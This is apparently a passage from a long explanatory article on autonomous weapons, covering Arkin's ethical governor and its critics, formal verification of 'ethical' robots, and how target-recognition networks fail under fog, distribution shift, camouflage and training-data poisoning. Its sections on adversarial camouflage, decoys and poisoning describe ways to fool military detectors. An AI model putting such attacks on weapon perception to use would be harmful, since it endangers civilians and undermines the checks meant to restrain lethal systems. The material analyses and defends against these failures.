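Engineers could reverse the default so that the governor permits an attack only after receiving a positive statement that no protected site is nearby. The robot would then not fire wherever its information was incomplete, including where its map had a gap. A commander might accept that restriction at sea, but in a city it could make the weapon almost useless. The change also would not prevent an attack if the map wrongly showed the area as clear.

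### Is this ethical reasoning?

The roboticist Noel Sharkey's main objection to the governor is that it depends on perception. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls it a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. He writes that by itself it cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. His further claim that it has no inference engine goes too far. The prototype used a small logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp, though no interpreter could have recovered the missing cemetery.

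Sharkey also separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In an attack near a school with 200 children, he says, such software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. The governor's search over weapons and positions addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, it relies on the table and the necessity rating, which people have to fill in beforehand.

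Arkin, Ulam and Wagner largely concede the point about perception. They write that accurate target discrimination is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", although they expect better sensors, faster processing and networked data to eventually let robots outperform humans. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a reply to critics written around 2013, Arkin lists recognizing people who are out of the fight among the unsolved problems. He describes the research as "baby-steps", does not claim to have a "fieldable solution" and supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. He opposes an outright ban as premature because he thinks robots could one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

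Arkin's other answer is to narrow the task. He told Weng that nobody can capture all of the law of war in software, so a designer should encode only the rules that matter for a particular mission, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would also keep these robots out of counterinsurgency. A narrower mission needs fewer rules, but it doesn't always make the facts easier to perceive. A robot clearing a building may meet surrendering soldiers and hiding families at close range, with very little time to tell them from defenders.

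In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the idea of an ethical governor. He argues that comparing it to a steam engine's governor hides a conflict of interest. The engine's owner wants the governor to work, since otherwise the engine may wreck itself, but an army may sometimes gain if the governor fails to restrain its robots. Matthias also denies that moral behaviour consists of correcting deviations from a reference action, because this leaves no place for conscience or dissent. Finally, he criticises the design for confusing laws, rules of engagement and moral rules.

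Matthias gave Reisener and Lehr (2012) an example of contradictory rules in their German interview, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. Arkin's book on the project quotes rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, while another makes an enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory a legitimate target, which Matthias reads as including airliners. He concludes that such contradictory rules cannot bind a machine. The governor's structure partly resolves this conflict. If its programmers encode the protection of civilians as a prohibition, that rule overrides the other whenever the two conflict, provided that the robot's perception system has identified the aircraft as civilian. The structure cannot correct a bad rule if no prohibition conflicts with it.

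Matthias's questions about oversight are harder to answer. He asked who had read, checked and approved the program code, and whether the enemy, who has an interest in being treated morally, could inspect it. He argued that independent outsiders should design such modules, because the military writes its own rules of engagement in secret and has no interest in rules that sometimes favour the other side. His suspicion of military motives is debatable, since armies also have reasons to avoid war crimes, but his case for independent checking doesn't depend on it, because even well-meaning developers can publish an algorithm with a branch missing.

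Sharkey also objects to the vocabulary. A related component of Arkin's architecture models "guilt" as a single number that rises when the robot registers an ethical violation, which it relies on human input to do. When the number passes a set limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat in a care home, which keeps the residents warm without being ethical, and suggests that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. Arkin told Weng that the mechanism is meant to make the robot less likely to fire again in similar circumstances after a strike does more damage than it predicted. That may be a sensible safeguard under either name, but it would not have helped in the cemetery case unless someone told the robot afterwards what it had hit.

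Arkin doesn't claim that his robots are moral agents. He writes that they don't need the full moral faculties of humans and that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. On that view, the governor is a filter that blocks unlawful attacks, and Matthias's point about conscience is an objection to the name "ethical governor" more than to the device. Treating the governor as a filter is also better for verification, because engineers can test whether it blocks what it should but have no test for whether a machine has a conscience.

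### From the prototype to later systems

Nothing in Arkin's statements suggests that any army has fielded the governor. He told Weng in February 2017 that the project had ended around 2010 and that the system "was not intended to be fielded", though he hoped others would use its core ideas. In an earlier interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he said he didn't know whether the Defense Department would adopt the work, which it had funded with a three-year, $300,000 grant. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said. Armed forces rarely publish their targeting software, so a similar component could exist without outsiders knowing.

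The ethical governor has been adapted mostly for uses outside weapons. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin surveys its successors and judges that battlefield use of the technology is "likely a decade or two away". His group adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that steps in when a person with early Parkinson's disease and their caregiver begin to treat each other badly. This version takes its rules from occupational therapy manuals instead of the Geneva Conventions. The philosopher Sean Welsh rebuilt the governor with deontic logic and applied it to a wider range of moral problems.

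The most similar military work comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, where researchers put similar constraints on uncrewed undersea vehicles. They check the mission plan before the vehicle leaves, then monitor the vehicle during the mission for imminent violations. In their tests, the vehicle had to search an area while staying out of forbidden regions, a rule that depends on position and needs no judgement about people.

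Two British groups changed Arkin's method. In Bristol, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield built a layer that predicts the consequences of each action a robot might take. They tested it on two small humanoid robots, whereas Arkin's team had worked only in simulation. Louise Dennis and her colleagues added formal verification, setting out to prove that their software always selects the most ethical plan available to it. Arkin's team had shown only that its governor gave the intended answer in a handful of scenarios.

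## What can a mathematical proof establish about a robot's choices?

Testing an ethical governor in a handful of scenarios shows only what it does in those scenarios. When decision software works from a fixed list of true-or-false facts, engineers can often have a computer check every possible case. They call this formal verification, which means proving that a program, or a model of it, meets a specification written in logic. Researchers have done this for several "ethical" robots, none of them armed.

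### Searching every path through a program

Most of these proofs use model checking, the automatic search of every possible execution. Suppose a drone's software can be in one of three phases: watching a soldier, having approved a shot, or having fired. It also stores one fact, whether the soldier is surrendering, which makes six states in all. The soldier may raise his hands at any moment. The software approves a shot only if he is not surrendering, and it fires one step later. The engineers want this property to hold:

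*always: the drone fires → the soldier is not surrendering*

The model checker starts in state 1 and follows every step that the software or the soldier could take next.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| 1. Watching, not surrendering | 2 or 3 |
| 2. Watching, surrendering | None: the drone holds its fire |
| 3. Shot approved, not surrendering | 4 or 5 |
| 4. Fired, not surrendering | None: the run is over |
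| 5. Shot approved, surrendering | 6 |
| 6. Fired, surrendering | Violation |

The search reaches state 6 by the path 1, 3, 5, 6, in which the soldier raises his hands after the approval and the drone fires anyway. Engineers call such a path a counterexample. They can repair the fault by making the software reread the fact at the moment of firing and go back to watching if it has changed. State 5 then leads to state 2, no path leads to state 6, and the search ends after visiting the other five states. The property now holds in every execution of the model. Someone testing a real drone might never find the fault, because it appears only when a person surrenders in the short interval between the approval and the shot.

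### A robot that simulates its own actions

In 2014 Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol described a robot with a consequence engine. The engine simulates each action open to the robot, predicts the effects on the robot and people nearby, and keeps the least harmful actions. In their scenario, a person is walking towards a hole. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it may step in the way if the simulation predicts a fall. Each predicted outcome has a score, such as 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in.

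Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine in a form they could verify. For a set of available actions A, its selection rule is:

*harm(a, h) = the total score of the outcomes the engine predicts for h if the robot does a*

*best(h, A) = every action a in A such that harm(a, h) ≤ harm(b, h) for all b in A*

*ethical actions = best(robot, best(humans, A))*

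The engine first keeps the actions least harmful to humans, then narrows those to the ones least harmful to the robot. If several remain, the robot takes whichever brings it closest to its goal. An invented example with the original scores shows how the two filters work.

| Action | Harm to human | Harm to robot |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the goal while the human falls in | 10 | 0 |
| Step into the human's path and collide | 4 | 4 |
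| Collide at the edge of the hole, then fall in | 4 | 14 |

The first filter removes the first action, and the second filter leaves only "step into the human's path".

Because the ranking is strict, no amount of harm to the robot can outweigh the slightest harm to a human. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this is too simple for many situations, and that the engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. If a weapon used the same rule with civilians ranked first, the rule would forbid any attack expected to harm a civilian whenever holding fire would harm none. This is close to the strict substitute for proportionality described earlier.

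### What the proof covered on a five-by-five grid

To check a whole system, Dennis and colleagues needed a world with a finite number of states, so they built a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. A robot and two "humans" start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The engine predicts that any human on a square next to the hole will fall in.

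They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in this world the humans sometimes do. The robot moves in straight lines, so when the hole lies between it and an endangered human, the robot would fall in before reaching him.

They therefore proved something narrower. In this kind of software, a belief is a statement that the program has stored as true, written B(…). For the first human, h1, the property is:

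*always: if B(h1 is in danger) and B(there is a safe path to h1), then never afterwards B(h1 has fallen in)*

They proved the same property for the second human. They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely each outcome is. PRISM calculated that the first human never falls in and that the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875.

Both results about the second human are correct. In every run where he fell into the hole, the robot never believed at the same time that he was in danger and that it had a safe path to him. The property requires nothing of the robot in those runs, so it holds no matter how often he falls. Someone who read only the proof might wrongly think the second human was safe.

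The second human fell so often because of the robot's first move. The robot cannot detect danger until the humans have moved at least once, so it bases its first move only on distance to the goal and heads for the far corner. When both humans then approached the hole together, the hole lay between the robot and the second human. A preference for getting closer to the goal, which has nothing to do with ethics, had largely determined who would fall. The engine simulates one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move now will leave only bad options later. A drone that checks each shot separately could fail in the same way by flying to a position from which every useful shot endangers civilians.

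Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human falling in the hole, the robot falling in the hole, a human colliding, and the robot colliding. This gives 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations. They proved that whenever the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole, every other action is predicted to do so too. This result is more general than the one from the grid because it doesn't depend on where anyone stands. It shows that the engine applies its priorities correctly to whatever predictions it receives.

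### The same idea on physical robots

Winfield's group had tested the original engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, some of which played the humans. The rescuer had to drive towards a "human" to trigger that robot's built-in collision avoidance, which would turn it away from the hole. Dennis and colleagues report that with one endangered "human", the rescuer succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

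| With two "humans" | Grid, calculated by PRISM | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stays out of the hole | 100% | About 58% |
| Both stay out | 28% | 9% |

Rescue was much easier on the grid, because the robot could reach any square in one step. The e-pucks needed time to drive, and small differences in when and in which direction each "human" set off could decide whether the rescuer arrived. The proof and the physical trials also used different implementations of the same idea. The proof concerned a Java version with a strict ranking, while the e-pucks ran a Python program that added up weighted scores for each action.

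### An aircraft whose brakes fail

The Liverpool researchers in this group had already applied model checking to an uncrewed civilian aircraft. Its software normally follows plans that comply with the rules for pilots. If no plan is available or the current one isn't working, the software requests new ones from a route planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the software selects the plan whose violations are least serious.

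Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, give the example of an autonomous aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Four concerns apply, ranked from 1 (least serious) to 4: damage to the aircraft, damage to airport equipment, collision with a person, and collision with a crewed aircraft. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, so its worst violation has rank 2. Turning right endangers a member of staff (rank 3), and going straight on may hit a crewed aircraft (rank 4). The software turns left because that option's worst violation is the least serious of the three.

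The full study, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), showed that the software always chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof covers the choice between labelled plans, but not whether the labels are correct. In the earlier prototype, the researchers wrote the planners by hand for each scenario, so the routes came with the right labels. No aircraft flew, and some of the same researchers called the system "entirely hypothetical" in a later paper.

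The program listing in the earlier paper shows how much depends on such inputs. It gives the four ranks in reverse, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a crewed aircraft. The paper defines a smaller number as a less serious violation, so software with those ranks would roll straight into the crewed aircraft. The reported left turn suggests the researchers ran the software with the intended order. A proof that the software always picks the best-ranked plan would hold for either order.

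### A verified decision module on a walking robot

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, published by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues in 2019, linked proof more closely to physical robots. They used two NAO robots, which are small walking humanoids, and had one play the human. Their test rules were Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second and self-protection third. They don't recommend these laws for real use, and an armed robot couldn't follow the first one. The method would work for other ranked rules if engineers can score each action against them.

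The robot's ethical layer has a simulator that predicts the outcome of each task, a planner that proposes rescues, and a decision module that compares the predictions and picks a task. A recorder logs each decision. The team proved properties of only the decision module. For example, if the module picks a task that puts the robot in more danger than an alternative would, the alternative must be worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

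The team tested everything else in a small arena. In one experiment, the "human" walked towards a dangerous object, and the robot left its own route to block the way. It arrived from the side because the simulator's estimates of walking times were wrong, but it replanned about once a second and still got there. In another, the robot was ordered to go to the dangerous object, but obeyed only after stopping the "human". Bremner and colleagues report a single representative trial of each of their five experiments, which shows that the layer can work but gives no failure rate.

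This design has an advantage over the earlier work because software extracted the verified model from the Python code that ran on the robot. Nobody had to rewrite the decision module by hand, which could have introduced differences between the model and the code.

### Beliefs are not facts

All these proofs concern what the software does given its beliefs. To get from there to a statement about people, engineers need a second premise:

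*Proved about the software: always, fires → not B(surrendering)*

*Needed from perception: always, surrendering → B(surrendering)*

*Conclusion about the world: always, fires → not surrendering*

The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but model checking the decision software establishes only the first. In Bremner's arena, four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects, which made the second premise nearly true. Soldiers who want to surrender don't wear markers, and perception on a battlefield can at best make the second premise true most of the time.

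Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they write that "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". Such a proof is useful partly because it helps investigators. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because it calculates that this will avoid a crash. Certifiers may need to know which happened, since the remedies differ. If a robot with verified decision software shot a surrendering soldier, investigators could look first at its perception.

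### Too many states to search

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations a model checker may have to consider, a problem engineers call state explosion. Ten facts give 1,024 combinations and thirty give about a billion, not counting the order of events.

Bremner's team found that even a very small problem became much harder to verify when one task was added. When the decision module compared two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute on a desktop computer. With three tasks, the team stopped the search after a week without a result. They then added assumptions, mainly that the comparisons are consistent: if task A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This cut the search to 1,708,076 states, but each proof still took between 64 and 77 hours.

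Bremner and colleagues consider it enough to check three tasks, because the planner proposes three rescues when the robot's ordinary tasks would leave the human in danger. But in the rescue experiments, the module compared all five options (three rescues and two ordinary tasks). The result probably extends to five because the same comparison rule applies to every pair, although the team did not check that case.

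The proof holds only if the assumptions used to shrink the search are true. Consistency is a mild assumption, and the team gives an informal argument for it. Assuming that "no more than two people enter the area" would save far more computing time, but the proof would no longer apply if a third person entered. Engineers can add a monitor that detects when an assumption fails during operation, but the robot would still need a safe action to take.

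### One version, one set of numbers

A proof applies only to the program and settings that the engineers checked. In the consequence engine's rule, changing "≤" to "≥" would make the robot choose the most harmful action available. Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield have pointed out how easily someone could make an ethical controller harmful in this way. They see it as a danger of building such controllers at all, because a robot that can predict which actions would hurt people has most of what it needs to choose those actions.

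People will adjust a robot's settings more often than they will deliberately sabotage it. Bremner's robot treated anyone within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object as at risk, and the team reduced this to 1 metre for the last experiment. They didn't need to repeat the proof, because it takes "too close to danger" as an input and holds for any distance, even one centimetre. Similarly, a commander could make Arkin's governor far more permissive by adjusting its certainty threshold or its table of acceptable harm, without changing the verified code.

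Armies often update software and change rules of engagement, so a proof made before deployment needs repeating after every change to the logic. Automatic translation of the kind Bremner's team built reduces that work. A person still has to review every change to the numbers and judge whether it is acceptable.

### A proof concerns a model

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract object like a theorem, from a program running on a computer, which is a physical process. Mathematicians can prove things about the algorithm, but only observation can show whether a particular chip will carry out the instructions as the proof assumes. On this view, a proof can establish only that a machine will behave correctly if it works as described.

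Fetzer is right, but his objection applies to every calculation in engineering. A proof that a bridge can carry a load assumes that the steel is as strong as the supplier claims, and the proof is still useful. The objection matters more for robots than for most software, because the model has to include more than the computer. It may also have to describe motors, sensors, weather and the people nearby.

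Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between the engineers' model of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and notes that it can cause a robot to fail. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm that grasps debris in orbit. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, proved some properties of its software, and then ran the software in simulation and on a physical test rig. Tests on the rig revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

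Crude models can still catch many faults. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that had turned up while a robot was working in the field. That supports using models to find errors, but it doesn't show that a system is free of errors once the model reveals no more.

### Does undecidability rule out such proofs?

Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler argued in 2014 that mathematical logic limits what a moral machine can do, and they applied the argument to autonomous weapons. In their example, which they admit is artificial, a robot has two options. One is clearly better, but which one depends on whether a certain computer program will ever stop running. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so no algorithm can guarantee that the robot chooses correctly.

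The argument rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing's work made famous in 1936. Suppose a program H could examine any program and correctly report whether it will stop. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H reports, running for ever if H reports that D stops and stopping if H reports that D runs for ever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such program can exist.

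For any program P, one can write weapon software that first runs P and then, if P stops, shoots a prisoner. This software breaks the law exactly when P stops. A checker that could correctly judge all possible weapon software would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

But engineers only need a proof about one program, not a checker for all possible software, and they can write that program so that a proof is feasible. The test in Arkin's governor is a fixed formula with no loops, so it always finishes, and a computer can in principle try every combination of its inputs. The drone in the example above has six states. A computer can in principle search any program with a finite number of states exhaustively, though the search may take too long. Undecidability doesn't prevent engineers from rejecting every program they can't prove safe, though this policy rejects some harmless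 programs.

The theorem would matter more if a weapon had to predict what another arbitrary program will do, such as the software of an enemy drone, or if it could rewrite its own code without limit. Designers can rule out unlimited rewriting, and a robot that has to predict another program could hold its fire whenever it has no answer within a set time. For the systems that researchers have tried to verify, the obstacle has been the state explosion.

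### Where the field stands in 2026

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 report on a June 2024 workshop, treats verification as comparatively mature for decision software written as explicit rules. Such software is easier to inspect than a trained neural network, and researchers can so far prove much more about it. Verifying a whole system that combines the two kinds of component is harder.

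One approach gives each component a contract, which states what it assumes and what it guarantees. The four components of a planetary rover, for example, can each be verified by the method that suits them, as long as each component's guarantees supply what the next one assumes. The three-line argument about surrender has this form. But if the guarantee from perception holds only with some probability, so does the conclusion. The workshop's participants regard it as an open question how to combine a proof, a simulation and physical trials into an overall level of confidence. They expect contract languages that can express this kind of uncertainty to take 10 to 20 years, and certified systems that combine logical reasoning with machine learning to take more than 20. These are the estimates of a few dozen specialists, and progress could be faster.

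Only one of the workshop's eleven case studies is classed as defence. It is a French Army challenge in which soldiers in a vehicle work with ground robots and drones to cross territory undetected and disable traps. The evidence listed for it is physical experiments and simulation, described as preliminary, with no formal proof.

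## What goes wrong between the sensor and the rule?

A proof about a robot's decision software protects surrendering people only if the robot's perception system detects that they are surrendering. In most current systems, perception relies on a trained neural network, and nobody has written down what such a network classifies as a tank, a soldier or a surrender.

### How an image becomes an assertion

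A colour camera gives the software three numbers for each pixel, which measure the red, green and blue light. A thermal camera gives one, which measures the heat coming from that part of the scene, and a radar gives the strength of the echo from each direction and distance. A neural network multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the results and passes them through further layers that do much the same. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a developer. Developers collect images that people have labelled, and the algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the right label usually gets the highest number.

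The last layer produces one raw number for each label. A formula called softmax converts these into positive scores that add up to 1:

*score(label) = e^raw(label) ÷ (the sum of e^raw over all the labels)*

Suppose a classifier's raw numbers are 4 for "military tank", 1 for "military truck" and 0 for "civilian car". Softmax converts these to scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. *AutoDetect* (2025) uses these three labels for MilCivVeh, a set of 1,456 images from public online sources. A classifier with only these labels must give one of them to an ambulance, because softmax divides the whole score among the available labels.

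A test's labels also limit what it can show. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluates off-the-shelf detectors on military images, but it merges cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class. A detector could score perfectly on that test without being able to tell a bus from a troop carrier.

Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, scores of 0.936 and 0.999 both produce the same assertion, "target is a military tank", while 0.89 produces no assertion. Decision software that receives only the assertion can't distinguish a borderline case from a clear one.

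Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and which error endangers people depends on the assertion. A robot that mistakes a bus for a tank can attack it, so designers would want a high threshold for "tank". They would want a low threshold for "surrendering" because a robot that misses a surrender can kill the person, even though a low threshold makes surrender easier to fake.

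### What a score of 0.95 means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Engineers could check this by collecting 1,000 detections that scored about 0.95 and counting the correct ones. If only 800 are correct, the detector is overconfident.

The softmax formula does not guarantee that labels scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. If engineers divide the raw numbers in the tank example by 2 before applying the formula, the scores become 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. The label is still "military tank", but its score no longer passes a threshold of 0.9. Engineers use this adjustment, called temperature scaling, to correct overconfident networks. They test different divisors on labelled images and keep the one whose scores best match how often the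 labels are correct. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, reports that uncorrected models were overconfident and that recalibrating them after training reduced the overconfidence.

The correction is reliable only for images like those the engineers used to choose the divisor. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that calibration often breaks down when conditions change, and *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) warns of "dangerous overconfidence on shifted data". An army may have no labelled images from the area it is about to attack.

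Better calibration doesn't restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes. Recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another experiment, a detector was trained on one set of driving images and tested on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. On a battlefield, those could include bystanders and white flags.

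### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

Even accurately measured error rates can mislead when combatants are rare. Suppose a drone's camera films 10,000 people in a town, of whom 2 per cent are combatants. Its classifier flags 95 per cent of the combatants and 5 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 190 combatants and 490 civilians, so about 72 per cent of the people it flags are civilians.

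| | People seen | People flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 200 | 190 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 |

Only 190 of the 680 people flagged are combatants, or about 28 per cent. The other 72 per cent are what *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) calls the false discovery rate, the share of detections that are wrong. The general formula is:

*share of flagged people who are combatants = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))*

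Here b is the share of people seen who are combatants, s is the share of combatants the classifier flags, and f is the share of civilians it flags. With s fixed at 95 per cent, the result varies as follows.

| Combatants among people seen | 5% of civilians flagged | 1% of civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

The classifier would have to flag no more than about one civilian in a thousand for 95 per cent of the people it flags in the town to be combatants. The table also shows that where a commander uses the weapon can matter as much as the quality of the classifier.

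Test results can be misleading if combatants make up a larger share of the people in the test images than in the place where the robot will be used. If half the people in the test images are combatants, 95 per cent of those flagged will be combatants. When the same classifier flies over the town, where a much smaller share of people are combatants, the figure falls to 28 per cent, even with the same camera, weather and software. Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and there is a great deal of doubt when most flags are wrong.

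### Four facts at once

A lawful attack usually depends on several assertions. Before firing at a truck, a robot might need to establish that it is a military truck, that no civilians are near it, that no protected site is near it, and that its crew isn't surrendering. If each assertion is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

*0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92*

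At least one assertion is therefore wrong in about one scene in 13. With ten assertions, the chance that all are right falls to 82 per cent. Some of these errors only make the robot hold its fire, but others, like the missing cemetery in Arkin's test case, let it attack.

Independence is doubtful, because all four assertions may come from the same camera, with its view obscured by the same smoke. If the errors always occurred in the same scenes, all four assertions would be right in 98 per cent of scenes instead of 92, but all four would be wrong in the other 2 per cent. Smoke that hides a white flag may also hide the civilians behind the truck, so the harm estimate would not stop an attack that the surrender rule should have blocked. Checking 20 video frames instead of one doesn't help much if the smoke is in all of them.

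The 98 per cent figure is also an average over many conditions. If dusk reduces the accuracy of each assertion to 90 per cent, all four are right in only about 66 per cent of scenes, even if their errors at dusk are independent.

### Measured losses when conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Even moving a system to another country can cause one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a small network trained to read German road signs. It labelled 96.5 per cent of German test images correctly, but only 88.2 per cent of Belgian ones and 81.5 per cent of Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed the types of sign that Germany doesn't have.

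Detectors can perform worse on images taken from the air. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, the detector Cascade R-CNN performed 50 per cent worse on VisDrone, a set of drone images, than on two standard sets of ground-level photographs. Faster R-CNN performed 30 per cent worse on TinyPersons, another aerial set. The survey attributes the losses to flying height and camera characteristics. Both detectors are several years old and newer ones may do better, but a person seen from high up still covers only a few pixels.

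*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested detection with a colour camera from heights of 9 to 117 metres, on recordings the developers had kept out of training. Coverage of a motionless person in earth tones was between 0 and 7.5 per cent. The study concludes that benchmark scores "do not carry to the field". It concerns search and rescue, but the failure also matters for weapons, because a wounded soldier or a farmer sheltering in a ditch may lie still in earth-coloured clothes.

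*A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports that rain, fog and snow reduce the contrast of drone images and make vehicles harder to detect. Developers can improve detection in these conditions by training on bad-weather images, which has generally worked better than cleaning up each image before detection, according to *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026). But developers often lack such images of military targets. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues found in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) that an existing set of military drone images didn't cover the range of real-world conditions, so they made thermal, night-time and other versions of it. Such artificial images can reveal weaknesses in a detector, but a good result on them is weaker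 evidence than one on real night-time recordings.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Camouflage is a distribution shift that an enemy creates on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured its effect at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on 303 photographs of seven types of camouflaged vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a detector names objects with how well it locates them.

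To try to remedy this, Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, then retrained the detector on a mixture of original and edited images.

| Test images | Trained on plain vehicles only | Trained with artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 70.9 |
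| All camouflaged images | 56.8 | 69.9 |

The remedy recovered less than half of the overall loss. It also lowered the result for multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, because the generator's imitations of it were poor. Training the generator on real examples raised that result to as much as 79.8 but lowered the overall figure to 64.9. Preparing a detector for one disguise can therefore make it worse at handling another.

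The vehicles in these photographs were mostly close and clearly visible from the ground, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Finding them at all might be harder from a drone. The test also used one detector and only military vehicles, so it doesn't show how often camouflage would lead to attacks on civilian vehicles.

Other researchers design patterns to defeat detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes computer-generated camouflage that blends a vehicle into nearby grass, buildings or water while keeping its shape. If such a pattern worked, it would usually save the enemy's vehicle. Decoys can be more dangerous for civilians, because a dummy tank beside a block of flats may draw a strike there.

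An enemy can also make measured error rates irrelevant. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of the tanks in a large test. If the missed tanks were all parked under a certain kind of net, an enemy who discovers this can cover every tank with that kind of net. The detector may then miss nearly all of that enemy's tanks, although the test result was correct.

Interference can start before the weapon reaches the battlefield. *AutoDetect* studies poisoning attacks, in which someone puts manipulated images into a detector's training data. Developers who rely on public images because they lack military ones may be especially exposed. Homeland Security Newswire's opinion piece *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that if a weapon keeps learning after deployment, an enemy could also use camouflage and electronic warfare to distort the data it learns from.

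### What engineers can prove about a neural network

Engineers can prove some properties of a trained network, and the most common is local robustness. It concerns one image x, its label c and a small limit ε on how far each pixel value may change:

*for every image y: if no pixel value in y differs from x by more than ε → label(y) = c*

Testing can't establish that a network gives the same answer for every permitted image, because there are far too many to test. Verification tools calculate with ranges instead. For example, a toy network might take an image with two pixels, a and b, and answer "tank" whenever 2a − b − 0.3 is above zero. If the original image has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1, then a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible result is 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, so every permitted image gets the answer "tank". If each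 pixel may change by up to 0.3, the result can fall to 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the image with a = 0.3 and b = 0.5 is a counterexample.

In a real network, the calculated ranges become too wide as they pass through many layers. The tools then split the problem into smaller cases until each has a clear answer or time runs out.

The 2026 competition compared 13 such tools. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, produced these results on four of the tests.

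| Network | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | The label stays the same when between 1 and 150,528 pixel values change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified version of YOLO, an object detector | At least one detection still identifies the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
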